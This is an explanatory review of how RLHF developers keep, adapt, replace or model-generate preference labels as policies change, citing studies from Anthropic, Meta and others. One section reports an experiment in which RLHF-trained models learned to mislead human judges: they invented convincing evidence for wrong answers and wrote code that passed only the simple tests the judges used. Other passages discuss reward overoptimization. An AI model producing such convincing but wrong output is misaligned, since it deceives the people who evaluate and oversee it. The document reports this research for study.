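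Most of the other tests change the domain rather than the policy. In one, DIAL used labeled English comparisons of answers to legal questions, along with unlabeled Korean translations, to raise accuracy on Korean from 60% to 68%. That nearly matches the 69% reached by a reward model trained on labeled Korean comparisons. Moving from short fragments of student essays to whole essays was much harder. The correlation with human scores rose from 0.52 to 0.58, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on labeled essays.

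Translating an answer changes its form but mostly preserves its merits. A whole essay, however, has qualities that a fragment can't have, such as the order of its arguments. A later model's outputs could differ from older ones in either way. Phrasing the same kind of program differently is like translation, while writing a kind of program that the old models couldn't write is more like going from a fragment to a whole essay.

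In one experiment, Wu and Choudhury adapted a reward model to a changing policy. They used PPO to train a 2-billion-parameter policy to decide which of 227 questions to answer and which to refuse. Some were harmful, and others only sounded harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. After each pass through the questions, they sampled new responses and adapted the reward model to them. In three runs, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out questions. However, the task has only two kinds of correct behavior, and the old responses already included both, so the policy could not move beyond the kinds of behavior the data covered.

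### Reading the policy's internal states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward model the policy's hidden states as well as the text. A hidden state is a vector that the policy computes for each token as it processes a response. In 200 responses from UltraFeedback, the hidden states of two preferred or two rejected responses were more alike on average than those of one preferred and one rejected response. The difference was larger in the policy's deeper layers. This suggests that hidden states contain some information about quality.

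Their method, R2M, blends the reward model's representation of a response with a summary of the policy's hidden states. The reward model's share of the blend starts at 100% and falls to 60% or 70%. After each policy update, the researchers also adjust the layer that produces the summary and the layer that computes the score. They use new pairs in which the response the reward model scores highest counts as preferred and the one it scores lowest counts as rejected. Another term in the loss widens the gaps between scores, as in MetaRM.

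So the old labels affect training only through the reward model it starts from. In the table, chat results are length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates for Llama 3 8B, and summary results are win rates for a 2.8-billion-parameter model against reference summaries, judged by GPT-4.

| Reward model | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Updated on its own labels, without hidden states | 31.0% | 66.9% |
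| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Updating the reward model using only its own labels improved results in chat but worsened them in summaries, while adding the hidden states improved both. R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback's test comparisons from 72.3% to 78.6%, a surprisingly large gain with no new outside labels. However, the test used fixed responses rather than the trained policy's own.

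Huang and colleagues credit the gains to the reward model following the policy in real time. A simpler possibility is that the policy's hidden states give the reward model a second representation of each response, which could help even if those states never changed. Replacing them with random noise lowered the chat result to 25.4%, so they contain useful information, but this doesn't show that they have to be current. Hidden states from the frozen starting policy would have been a better control.

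The theory doesn't settle the matter either. Huang and colleagues bound the reward model's error by

$$\sqrt{1-\gamma}\;C+S$$

where $S$ grows with the distribution shift, $C$ is a constant, and $\gamma$ measures how well the blended representation matches an ideal one. For an ordinary reward model, the bound is $C+S$. Hidden states reduce the first term and leave the shift term as it was. With $C=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the bound is 24% lower when $S=0.2$ but only 10% lower when $S=2$. The relative benefit therefore shrinks as the policy moves away, contrary to what the paper concludes from the same formula.

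### Preferences that the old labels don't determine

Suppose two groups of annotators agree on every old comparison but disagree about whether the JavaScript program should keep accented letters, which no old response contained. The old labels would be the same for both groups, as would the new policy's responses, probabilities and hidden states. Importance weighting, MetaRM, DIAL and R2M use only this information and what the underlying models already learned elsewhere. Each method would therefore produce the same reward model for both groups, and that model would be wrong about accented letters for one of them.

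None of the four methods adds human judgments about kinds of output missing from the old data. They can help when the old comparisons contain relevant judgments that ordinary training uses poorly. For example, if a few old pairs compared programs with and without comments, and most of a new policy's programs differ in whether they have comments, giving those pairs more weight could improve the ranking of the new programs. R2M can also use what the policy learned about good answers in its earlier training, but that knowledge is not these annotators' judgment.

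The language-model experiments measured either the quality of the final policy or the reward model's accuracy on fixed comparisons. None checked the adapted reward model against human comparisons of the trained policy's own responses. Developers ultimately want a better policy, but a policy can improve for reasons other than a more accurate reward model, as the moved KL reference showed.

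## When should developers keep, discard or replace old human comparisons?

Adapting old labels can't supply missing judgments, so developers also buy new comparisons. Anthropic and Meta kept nearly all of their old comparisons for training reward models. But when Meta trained a policy directly on comparisons with DPO, it mainly used the latest batches.

### Three collection schedules

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons in three stages. Crowdworkers first compared responses from a 52-billion-parameter model with no preference training, producing 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They then compared responses that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, usually 16. This added 54,000 comparisons. Finally, for about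 five weeks, they compared responses from policies trained with RLHF, which the researchers updated roughly once a week. This added 22,000.

In each round of this last stage, the researchers mixed the new comparisons with all the old ones and trained new reward models and policies. Their reward models had become less reliable on high-scoring responses. Few of the old pairs contained such responses, but the latest policies wrote more of them. Because RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, the researchers also had crowdworkers judge responses from several versions of the policy at once.

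Adding comparisons every week makes a dataset larger as well as newer, so Bai and colleagues ran a test that held the size fixed. They trained one reward model on 44,000 comparisons from the first stage and another on about 15,000 from each of the three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model. Replacing two thirds of the old comparisons with newer ones helped, although the crowdworkers had probably also become better at the task. They did not train a third reward model on the newest comparisons alone, so it is unclear whether the remaining old ones contributed anything.

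Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons had a flaw that came from how they were collected, not from their age. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful behavior and, at each turn, continued the conversation with the more harmful of two responses. The pairs showed which responses to avoid, but rarely what a good answer to a harmful request looks like. Policies trained on them often answered even slightly sensitive questions by recommending therapy or professional help. More comparisons of the same kind would not have fixed this, but training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly did. The researchers planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response in future.

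Meta collected far more data for its next generation of models, with 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches that grew from 5,561 to 249,356 (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). The researchers warn that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the policy's outputs change, so they collected comparisons of the latest model's outputs before each new round of tuning. They trained the reward models on all the batches, but recent batches made up more of the data because they were larger. The last four contained 55% of the comparisons and the first seven contained 20%.

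Touvron and colleagues also kept public datasets of responses from other models, including Anthropic's dataset. They had used this data to train their first reward models, before they had enough comparisons of their own. They saw no harm from keeping the older data and thought it might make the reward model harder to exploit.

Discarding old material did cause a problem at another stage, when the team fine-tuned each version of the chat model on the responses that the reward model had scored highest. For the third version, the team used only responses from the second, and the new model was worse at writing rhyming poems. Touvron and colleagues report that adding the best responses from all earlier versions solved the problem, but they give no figures.

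*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training. In each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but for DPO it used mainly the latest batches, which contained responses from the best models of the previous rounds. According to the paper, Meta did this because these responses are closer to what the policy in training produces.

The difference makes sense because the two methods use comparisons differently. The Llama 3 team used the reward model to pick the best of 10 to 30 new responses to each prompt, then fine-tuned the next model on the chosen responses. Old comparisons could therefore influence which new responses were chosen without the policy training on the old responses themselves, as it does in DPO.

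Meta's annotators also improved some of the responses they had chosen, by editing them or asking the model to revise them. The team ranked the edited version above both originals. An edited response can be better than anything the current model writes, so later models may take longer to surpass it.

### What new comparisons cost

Lambert describes buying human comparisons as expensive and hard to postpone. Developers usually buy them from companies that manage many annotators. A buyer who needs comparisons of mathematics or code has to book annotators weeks ahead. If the next model is late, the buyer can't easily reschedule the work, because the company has already planned its annotators' time.

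A typical contract for comparison data provides weekly batches over six weeks, and a small contract costs about $500,000. Buyer and seller spend the first weeks refining the instructions, and the buyer usually discards a larger share of those batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. If it isn't, the annotators still continue comparing responses from a model that its developers no longer trust. Data that doesn't fit the buyer's training pipeline often becomes outdated before anyone uses it. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that didn't contribute to a final model.

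Even a well-run annotation contract produces comparisons that are slightly out of date. A developer who updates the policy every week, as Anthropic did, goes through about six versions during a six-week contract. If the annotators judge only the first version, their last batch will be five versions behind. The developer therefore has to keep giving them new versions throughout the contract.

Testing whether new comparisons are needed costs much less than buying a full set. At $20 per comparison, detecting a 15-point drop in a reward model's accuracy takes 75 comparisons and costs $1,500, while detecting a 5-point drop takes 640 and costs $12,800.

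### Pooling old and new batches

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of preference collection to compare ways of combining old and new batches. In each round, a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled the pairs. They then trained a reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters and used PPO to train a policy against it. They repeated nearly every setting with eight random seeds.

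Researchers compared training the reward model on all the batches so far, on the latest batch alone, and on a sample from all the batches no larger than one batch. The policy restarted from the same fine-tuned model each round. After the first round, gold reward collapsed below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at large distances with all three methods. Training on all the batches worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. The fixed-size sample did slightly better than the latest batch alone.

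By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had four times as many comparisons as the other two, so it may have led only because it had more data. A single batch covered only 1,000 instructions, and Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance. The fixed-size sample is a fairer test of the old comparisons. By the fourth round, about three quarters of that sample was older data, and the results were slightly better than with the latest batch alone.

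A mixture of older and newer comparisons did better than old comparisons alone in Anthropic's fixed-size test, and slightly better than new ones alone in the simulation.

Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the old reward models instead of the old comparisons. With the smaller reward models, averaging all four models' scores or parameters worked no better than using the newest model alone. With the larger ones, averaging the four scores or taking the lowest worked almost as well by the fourth round as pooling the comparisons. But both methods require running several reward models at once while training the policy.

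Most methods gained little after the third round, and all methods still showed some overoptimization after the fourth. New comparisons also did not repair a policy that had already overoptimized. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Its responses had become less varied, so further training had less to select from. Starting each round partway between the previous starting point and the latest policy worked better but did not fix the worst runs. A developer who discovers overoptimization late may therefore need to return to an earlier checkpoint as well as retrain the reward model.

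The experiment's design favors pooling old and new comparisons because the gold reward model that labels them never changes, so old labels can't become wrong. The gold model also labels the fourth batch by the same standard as the first, whereas people may find better responses harder to tell apart. Because the policy restarted from the same small model each round, the experiment doesn't show how useful the first batch would be to a much more capable later model.

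### When standards change

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, studied the opposite case, in which people's preferences change while the responses come from the same source throughout. Their method, non-stationary DPO, gives each comparison a weight that shrinks with its age:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-1-t_i}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(u_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i})-u_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)\Big]$$

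Here $t_i$ is the time step when someone made comparison $i$, $T$ is the present, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The part in brackets is the ordinary DPO loss. With $\gamma=0.95$, a comparison from the latest step has weight 1, one from about 14 steps earlier counts half as much, and one from 99 steps earlier has weight 0.006.

Suppose a dataset covers 100 equal steps and preferences changed 20 steps ago. Ordinary DPO gives the labels collected since then 20% of the total weight, while non-stationary DPO gives them 65%.

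The researchers simulated such changes with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In one experiment, they used one reward model to label UltraFeedback pairs up to a certain date and another to label later pairs. They varied the date and the share of pairs on which the two reward models disagreed. When the change was recent and affected most pairs, non-stationary DPO's accuracy in ranking test pairs was up to 20 percentage points higher than ordinary DPO's. The two methods did about equally well when the reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, or when nothing changed.

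In another experiment, preferences shifted gradually from American survey answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Non-stationary DPO ranked more than 60% of test pairs correctly, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding each comparison's date to the prompt, so that the model could learn the change itself, hardly helped.

These results concern the ranking of recorded responses, so they don't show whether the trained models wrote better ones. Down-weighting also leaves less usable data. With $\gamma=0.95$, the weights of 100 steps add up to about 20 steps at full weight. This did no harm in the test where nothing changed, but Wolf and colleagues found that smaller datasets made reward models easier to exploit.

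The theory also suggests that changing preferences take more comparisons to learn than stable ones. For a simplified class of policies, Son and colleagues proved that if the total amount of change is fixed, the shortfall from the best policy is at most of order $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Comparable bounds for stable preferences are of order $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons when preferences change, compared with four times as many when they are stable.

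Pooling old and new comparisons is better when the model's responses have changed but people's standards haven't, as seems to be the case in Meta's later chat data. Giving older comparisons less weight is better when standards have shifted a lot and recently, and developers can't tell which labels the shift affected.

When a developer knows exactly what changed, age is too crude a basis for weighting old comparisons. Suppose new instructions ask annotators to prefer code with few comments. Old labels that favored commented JavaScript are now wrong, but those that favored a working program over a broken one are still right. Down-weighting all the old labels would reduce the influence of both. The developer can instead relabel or remove only the pairs that differ mainly in their comments, and keep the rest at full weight.

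To find out whether annotators' standards have changed, a developer can ask current annotators to judge a sample of old pairs without seeing the old labels. If two annotators used to agree on 75% of pairs, and today's annotators match the old labels equally often, standards have probably changed little. By the earlier formula, about 70 pairs are enough to detect a fall in agreement to 60%. This check doesn't replace testing the reward model on current outputs.

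If a pair is labeled correctly but the policy already writes better responses than the preferred one, the developer can leave the pair out of DPO and still use it to train a reward model.

### Can people judge the new outputs?

New comparisons help only if annotators can tell which response is better, and this gets harder as models improve. In the Llama 2 project, the share of pairs that annotators rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply from the early batches to the late ones. Such labels contain little information. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the helpfulness pairs they rated "significantly better" but only 54.7% of these near-ties.

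The Llama 3 team trained only on pairs that received one of the two strongest of its four preference ratings. As models improve and fewer pairs pass, a rule like this makes each usable comparison more expensive. If the share that passes falls from 60% to 30%, the price of a usable comparison doubles.

Anthropic saw a similar trend. Its final reward model, trained on data from all three stages, was right on 74% of test pairs from the first stage, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. Bai and colleagues attribute the fall to better responses being harder to tell apart. Their crowdworkers also agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only 63% of about 320 pairs, and often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work.

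Comparisons between nearly equal responses mostly waste money. Mistakes that look right are more harmful, because annotators prefer the worse response and the reward model learns to score it higher. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes such mistakes more common. The researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. These judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more when they were right.

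| Task | Source of the reward | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Human judgments of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions | Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | The two easiest test cases | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Human judges approved of the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The judges put in at least as much effort, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs and testing them slightly more.

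People in a pilot study checked programs with two or three simple test cases, and the reward for programs imitated this. The trained model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. One of its programs passed every test that the judges wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but usually failed the judges' first test. The first JavaScript program has a bug that a simple test can miss. It inserts the last letter of each word instead of the first, so its output is correct for "trust", which starts and ends with the same letter.

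On the reading questions, the trained model learned to argue for wrong answers more consistently and to invent more believable evidence. When Wen and colleagues used correctness as the reward, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the faults came mostly from the feedback rather than from reinforcement learning.

The judges in this experiment marked single outputs as right or wrong. Seeing two responses side by side might expose some of the mistakes. The models were also small, and three minutes is very little time to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. The experiment is better evidence that training can produce convincing mistakes than it is of how often annotators miss them in current models' outputs.

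Repeatedly collecting new comparisons relies on annotators marking down any exploit the policy has learned. The simulated judges in the Atari and Pythia experiments could do so reliably. But if people approve of the exploit, each new batch of comparisons trains the next reward model to favor it.

Buying more comparisons of the same kind is a poor remedy. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is wrong at random, a developer needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels to learn as much as from error-free ones. If comparisons had the error rates in the table, the rise from 31.3% to 45.7% for programs would multiply the number needed by 19. The 58.5% error rate for answers is worse than a coin flip, so more such labels would strengthen the wrong preferences.

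One reason to keep old comparisons is that annotators probably labeled them more reliably than they can label today's subtler pairs, because older models made more obvious mistakes. However, the old labels may be less relevant to current models than new ones.

A developer with a fixed budget may do better to buy fewer new judgments and spend more on each. Annotators could then take more time, run every program against difficult cases, and check sources. If an expert judgment costs five times as much as a quick one but reduces the error rate from 40% to 20%, it is nine times as valuable by the same formula.

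## How do model-generated labels come to fill the gaps?

Careful human judgments are too slow and expensive for most of the text a policy writes during training, so developers have models judge it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of how models learn to flatter users, trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps on 128 new responses per step. Comparing those 128,000 responses in pairs would take 64,000 human judgments, or about $1.3 million at $20 each, and the study had 41 training conditions. The study used a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to score the responses instead.

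The need for new labels grows as training makes the policy's responses less like the ones people compared earlier. By the time people had labelled the new responses, the policy would have changed again. So a model compares them instead, and the developer trains on its labels as if people had given them.

### One new pair

Suppose a new policy writes two correct versions of the JavaScript program, one with comments and a shorter one without. Nobody has compared them. The developer gives both to a judge, which may be a reward model or a general language model, and the judge picks the commented version. The developer can then use the new comparison as it would an old one.

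The old human labels may have affected this choice if the developer trained the judge on them, put a few old comparisons in its instructions as examples, or used them only to test which judge agreed with people most often. The developer may instead have reused the old prompt and ignored the label.

Reversing every old label would affect these cases differently. A judge trained on the reversed labels might pick the version without comments. If the developer used the labels only to test candidate judges, each judge would give the same verdict as before, but the developer might choose a different judge. If the developer reused only the prompt, nothing would change. A dataset of human preferences can therefore appear in a model's list of training data even if none of its judgments affected the model.

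Model labels can also replace human ones on old pairs. A developer might take the two programs in an old pair, add five new ones, have several language models score all seven, and then pair the highest-scoring program with the lowest-scoring one. If those happen to be the two old programs, the higher-scoring one is labeled as preferred, even if the human annotators chose the other.

### Pseudo-labelling

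*West-of-N* (2024) describes a simple way to extend old labels to new responses. A developer trains a preference model on labelled comparisons, samples two responses from the current policy, and labels the pair according to which response the model predicts is more likely to win. The developer then trains a new reward model on the old and new pairs together. The preference model can be one that compares two responses directly, because only the new reward model has to score single responses during policy training.

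The labeller has no new information about what people want, so its labels can make a guess look like a fact. Suppose it gives the commented program a 55% chance of winning, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.2. If $q$ is the probability that training aims for and $\Delta$ is the new reward model's score gap, the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\Delta}=\sigma(\Delta)-q$$

With $q=0.55$, the slope is zero at a gap of 0.2, and the new reward model copies the labeller. But a pseudo-label records only which program won, so $q=1$ and the slope at that gap is −0.45. Training then widens the gap, whether or not people would prefer the commented program.

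Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, also used the agreement among a policy's own answers. They first trained a reward model on comparisons for 10,000 instructions and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA policy. The policy then wrote ten answers to each new instruction, and a smaller model grouped the answers that meant the same thing. If the largest group contained at least half the answers, the researchers labelled its highest-scoring answer under the reward model as preferred and a random answer from outside the group as rejected. They retrained the reward model on the original comparisons plus these new pairs, then retrained the policy from its starting point.

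When the original data were human comparisons, the policy's human-judged win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 55.1% to 57.4%. Each figure is based on 805 instructions and has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the gain could be due to chance. Ackermann and colleagues wrote their own version of the method and found that it performed worse than their staged retraining.

Lang and colleagues compared ways of labelling the new pairs, using language models instead of human annotators for both the original comparisons and the evaluation. Without any new pairs, the policy's win rate was 46.8%.

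| Source of the new labels | Labels that match the simulated annotator | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The policy compares two answers | 52% | 46.0% |
| The reward model compares two answers | 56% | 48.9% |
| Largest group of answers, all instructions | 55% | 48.7% |
| Largest group of answers, at least half in agreement | 59% | 50.2% |

The best labels were right only 59% of the time, so they can't have added much information about each pair. Some of the benefit may come from training the reward model on the policy's current style of answer, since a variant that used the new answers without labelling them reached 49.1%.

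The agreement rule also limits where the new labels can help. Lang and colleagues note that it tended to reject open-ended instructions. For example, it accepted a request to explain why the sky is blue but rejected one for a five-word sentence about the user's day. The right answer to open-ended instructions depends most on taste, and for those it rejected, the retrained reward model still had only the original comparisons to learn from.

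### Reward models that update along with the policy

Lang and colleagues retrained their reward model once, after policy training had ended. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) update the reward model at every training step. Their method, SAVE, starts with a reward model trained on preference pairs in the usual way and adds a second output that estimates the average score of the policy's responses to a given prompt.

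At each step, the policy writes several responses to a prompt. Those that score above the estimated average count as good, and those below it as bad. Suppose the estimate is 1.1 and four responses score 2.0, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.1. Early in training, SAVE discards responses that score close to the average. With a cutoff distance of 0.85, only the first and last remain. The reward model then trains to score the first even further above the average and the last even further below it, and the policy trains on the updated scores. The cutoff shrinks to zero as training continues, so the reward model eventually learns from responses close to the average too.

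SAVE raised the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%, without new human labels or an outside judge. A policy trained with the improved reward model had a 54.2% win rate on AlpacaEval, up from 51.7%. The reward benchmarks use fixed responses, so they don't measure whether the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses.

Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, ordinary policy training finds responses on which the reward model has a high loss, which makes them useful for further training. But the reward model itself supplies the labels used to calculate that loss. If it overrates answers with invented sources, those answers will score above the average, count as good, and score even higher after the next update. Lang and colleagues kept the original comparisons in the retraining data, which could limit such a change.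 SAVE's updates use only new responses, so the original preferences affect only the starting point.

As the R2M experiments showed, training a reward model on its own labels can help with one task and hurt with another.

### Judges that follow written criteria

A developer can also skip the reward model and ask a general language model to judge responses by written criteria. Anthropic's constitutional AI (2022) was an early example. Anthropic wrote a list of principles, and a language model used them to decide which of two responses was less harmful. These labels replaced human labels for harmlessness, but Anthropic still used human comparisons for helpfulness. UltraFeedback (2023) had GPT-4 rate several models' responses on qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Lambert explains that these ratings could then be turned into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated response with a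 random lower-rated one.

With a prompted judge, people write instructions instead of judging the responses themselves. Annotators who favored readable code showed what they meant by "readable" through many separate decisions, whereas an instruction to favor readable code leaves the model to decide what counts as readable. Written criteria are much easier to change, though. A developer who decides that code should have fewer comments can edit one sentence and run the judge again.

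*From Preference Data to Personalization* used 18,064 prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 12,759 from Chatbot Arena, both older human preference datasets, for training, without their preference labels. A judge model scored each new response from 1 to 5, using criteria that varied by training condition. The researchers could therefore reward different behavior on the same prompts, regardless of which responses the original human raters had preferred.

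### How much of the labelling do people still do?

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million existing preference pairs from public datasets and used 26 million of them to train a family of reward models. Human annotators took part only in the first stage, which covered 80,000 initial pairs and fewer than 1 million others. People therefore checked at most about 2.7% of the 40 million pairs, and language models and reward models checked the rest.

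The researchers used the few human-verified labels to test reward models, choose new pairs and help language models label them. In each of eight rounds, they trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on the human-verified ones. They then retrieved more pairs similar to those it got wrong or was unsure about. For each pair it got wrong, they retrieved eight similar pairs. If it gave the preferred response a probability $p$ above 0.5, they retrieved $8(1-p)$, rounded up, so a probability of 0.8 led to two new pairs. The instructions for the language models that labelled these new pairs included similar human-verified examples.

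In the second stage, the researchers kept a pair's existing label if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with it, and otherwise used the language models to decide. They also trained a separate reward model on only the human-verified pairs and used it as another filter, so a small number of human labels influenced millions of decisions.

A test of the first round suggests that this influence mattered. Adding pairs filtered by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while adding pairs filtered by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models human-verified examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with showing them none. But "human" here includes annotators who used search engines and language models, as long as they made the final decision themselves.

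Liu and colleagues first tried to generate new responses to the collected prompts, but this was too expensive at that scale. Their dataset therefore doesn't cover the outputs of later policies. Other developers fill that gap by using the finished reward models to score a new policy's responses.

*Rufus-Air* (2026) describes one such case. In the last stage of training, the developers took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, had their policy write new responses, and scored these with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They used Anthropic's old responses and labels only to examine the dataset beforehand. The reward model gave the old preferred responses an average score of −4.2 and the rejected ones −8.4, so it agreed with the annotators on average, but these averages don't show how often it agreed on individual pairs. The human judgments that affected the new policy were mainly those used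 to build the reward model. On a creative-writing benchmark judged by a language model, the policy's win rate rose from 38.6% to 53.0%.

The developers also tried prompts from HelpSteer3, the dataset with the JavaScript example. The reward model had trouble scoring responses to these more complex prompts, and the policy became worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions, so the developers used the simpler, older HH-RLHF prompts. A model judge can label any number of new responses, but its weaknesses may limit which prompts a developer can use.

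### Longer chains and other uses of old labels

Human judgments can also pass through more than one model before they reach a new pair. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) started with votes on stories posted on Reddit and counted the story with more votes as preferred. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on these preferences and had it relabel pairs of human-written stories. They then trained smaller judges on the new labels instead of the original votes, and used those judges to compare the stories that policies wrote during training.

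*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) used existing labels to filter a model's judgments. For each comparison from four public sources, a large Qwen model wrote criteria, a verdict on each criterion and an overall preference. The researchers discarded every pair where this preference contradicted the dataset's label, then drew training examples for a smaller judge from the roughly 109,000 pairs that remained. This removes many of the Qwen model's mistakes. But where the dataset's label came from a person and was right, it also removes an example that could have taught the smaller judge something the Qwen model missed. Some of the labels didn't come from people, because one source made its pairs by inserting bugs into working programs.

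Thomson Reuters used human expertise in yet another way to train a model for legal, tax and news work. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe how experts wrote research questions and lists of what a good answer should contain. Several models then continued the same partly finished research task, and the team chose between their outputs by one of three rules:

- For plans and research steps, the output of the stronger model counted as preferred, with no judgment of the individual pair.
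- For summaries and reports, a language model checked each claim against the sources, and the output with the best-supported claims won. The team dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.10.
- When a model should have searched for information, a program preferred an output that used a search tool to one that answered from memory.

For other pairs, the team used expert-written documents. A model turned a document into a question, and a judge with access to the document compared several models' answers. The percentage of labels made by humans would be a poor description of this dataset, because the experts' knowledge entered through the documents, questions and criteria.

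Thomson Reuters also used language models as judges in the later reinforcement learning stage, and experts helped to calibrate them. Since experts could not review a judge again after every change to its instructions, the team first ran a cheaper test of consistency. They had the judge score the same answers repeatedly and calculated

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}-1}$$

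where $\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}$ is the variance of single scores across different answers to a prompt, and $\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}$ is the variance when the judge scores one answer again. If these are 0.05 and 0.01, the ratio is 2, so real differences in the judge's opinion are twice as large as its random variation. A judge that always gave longer answers higher scores would also pass this test. Chen and colleagues therefore use it only to reject unreliable judges and still rely on experts to decide whether a judge's scores reflect quality.

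### Shortage or choice?

Some developers use model-generated labels because they lack human ones. Both Lang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues developed their methods for this reason. Lambert says that many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback or ready-made reward models to avoid collecting human data.

Other teams had different reasons. The *Rufus-Air* developers used an open reward model, instead of making their own or buying new labels, so that others could reproduce their training. Thomson Reuters used a program to check whether a model had used a search tool, because that is a matter of fact. Liu and colleagues found language models more efficient and reliable than their annotators on mathematics and code, since few annotators were experts in every kind of problem. However, fully automatic labelling gave them poor results, so they kept people in the process.

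A developer's reason for using a model to label pairs affects how to interpret its disagreements with people. If the model is a substitute for human annotators, a disagreement counts as the model's error. If the developer chose the model because it can run a program and the annotator can't, the annotator may well be wrong. This second argument doesn't apply to questions of taste, such as how many comments a program should have.

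According to Lambert, the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Even a published percentage could mislead. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people checked less than 3% of the preference pairs but influenced how models labelled many of the others.

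## Do model-generated labels preserve the human judgments?

A reward model trained on labels from a judge model that agrees with people on only 60% of pairs may still learn what people prefer if the judge's mistakes are random, but it may learn the opposite if they follow a pattern.

### Two judges that are right equally often

Suppose that people choose a commented program over an uncommented one 80% of the time. A judge copies their labels but flips 40% of them at random. The commented program then wins with probability

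$$0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.4=0.56$$

With 100 such labels, the majority would favour the wrong program about one time in ten, but with 1,000 this would almost never happen. Enough labels therefore show which program people prefer, but not how strongly they prefer it. In the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap falls from 1.39 to 0.24, so a policy trained with the same KL penalty would move less toward commented programs. A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for this with the earlier formula for label noise, which here gives $0.5+0.06/0.2=0.8$.

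A second judge copies people's labels except when one response has more needless jargon than the other. It then always picks the response with more jargon, which people like less. If this happens in 40% of pairs, the second judge also agrees with people 60% of the time. But its mistakes depend on something in the text, so a reward model can learn them. A million more labels from this judge would only train the reward model to reward jargon more precisely. Asking the judge about the same pair again wouldn't help, since it would make the same choice.

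An overall agreement rate can't distinguish these two judges, so researchers have to look at which pairs a judge gets wrong to find out whether its labels preserve human judgments.

### Features that models like more than people do

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features common in language models' writing: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite answers so that the two versions in a pair differed mainly in one feature. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three prompted judges.

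The models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. Reward models disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for list formatting, which people also liked. Prompted judges chose the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Across the five features, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

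Part of the cause may be in the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response contained jargon, that response was preferred 54.4% of the time. The tendency is slight, and jargon may simply have accompanied better answers. But a reward model that learned this tendency exactly would pick the response with jargon every time the pair had no other difference. As with other pseudo-labels, recording only the winners would then produce labels that favor jargon in all such pairs instead of about 54% of them.

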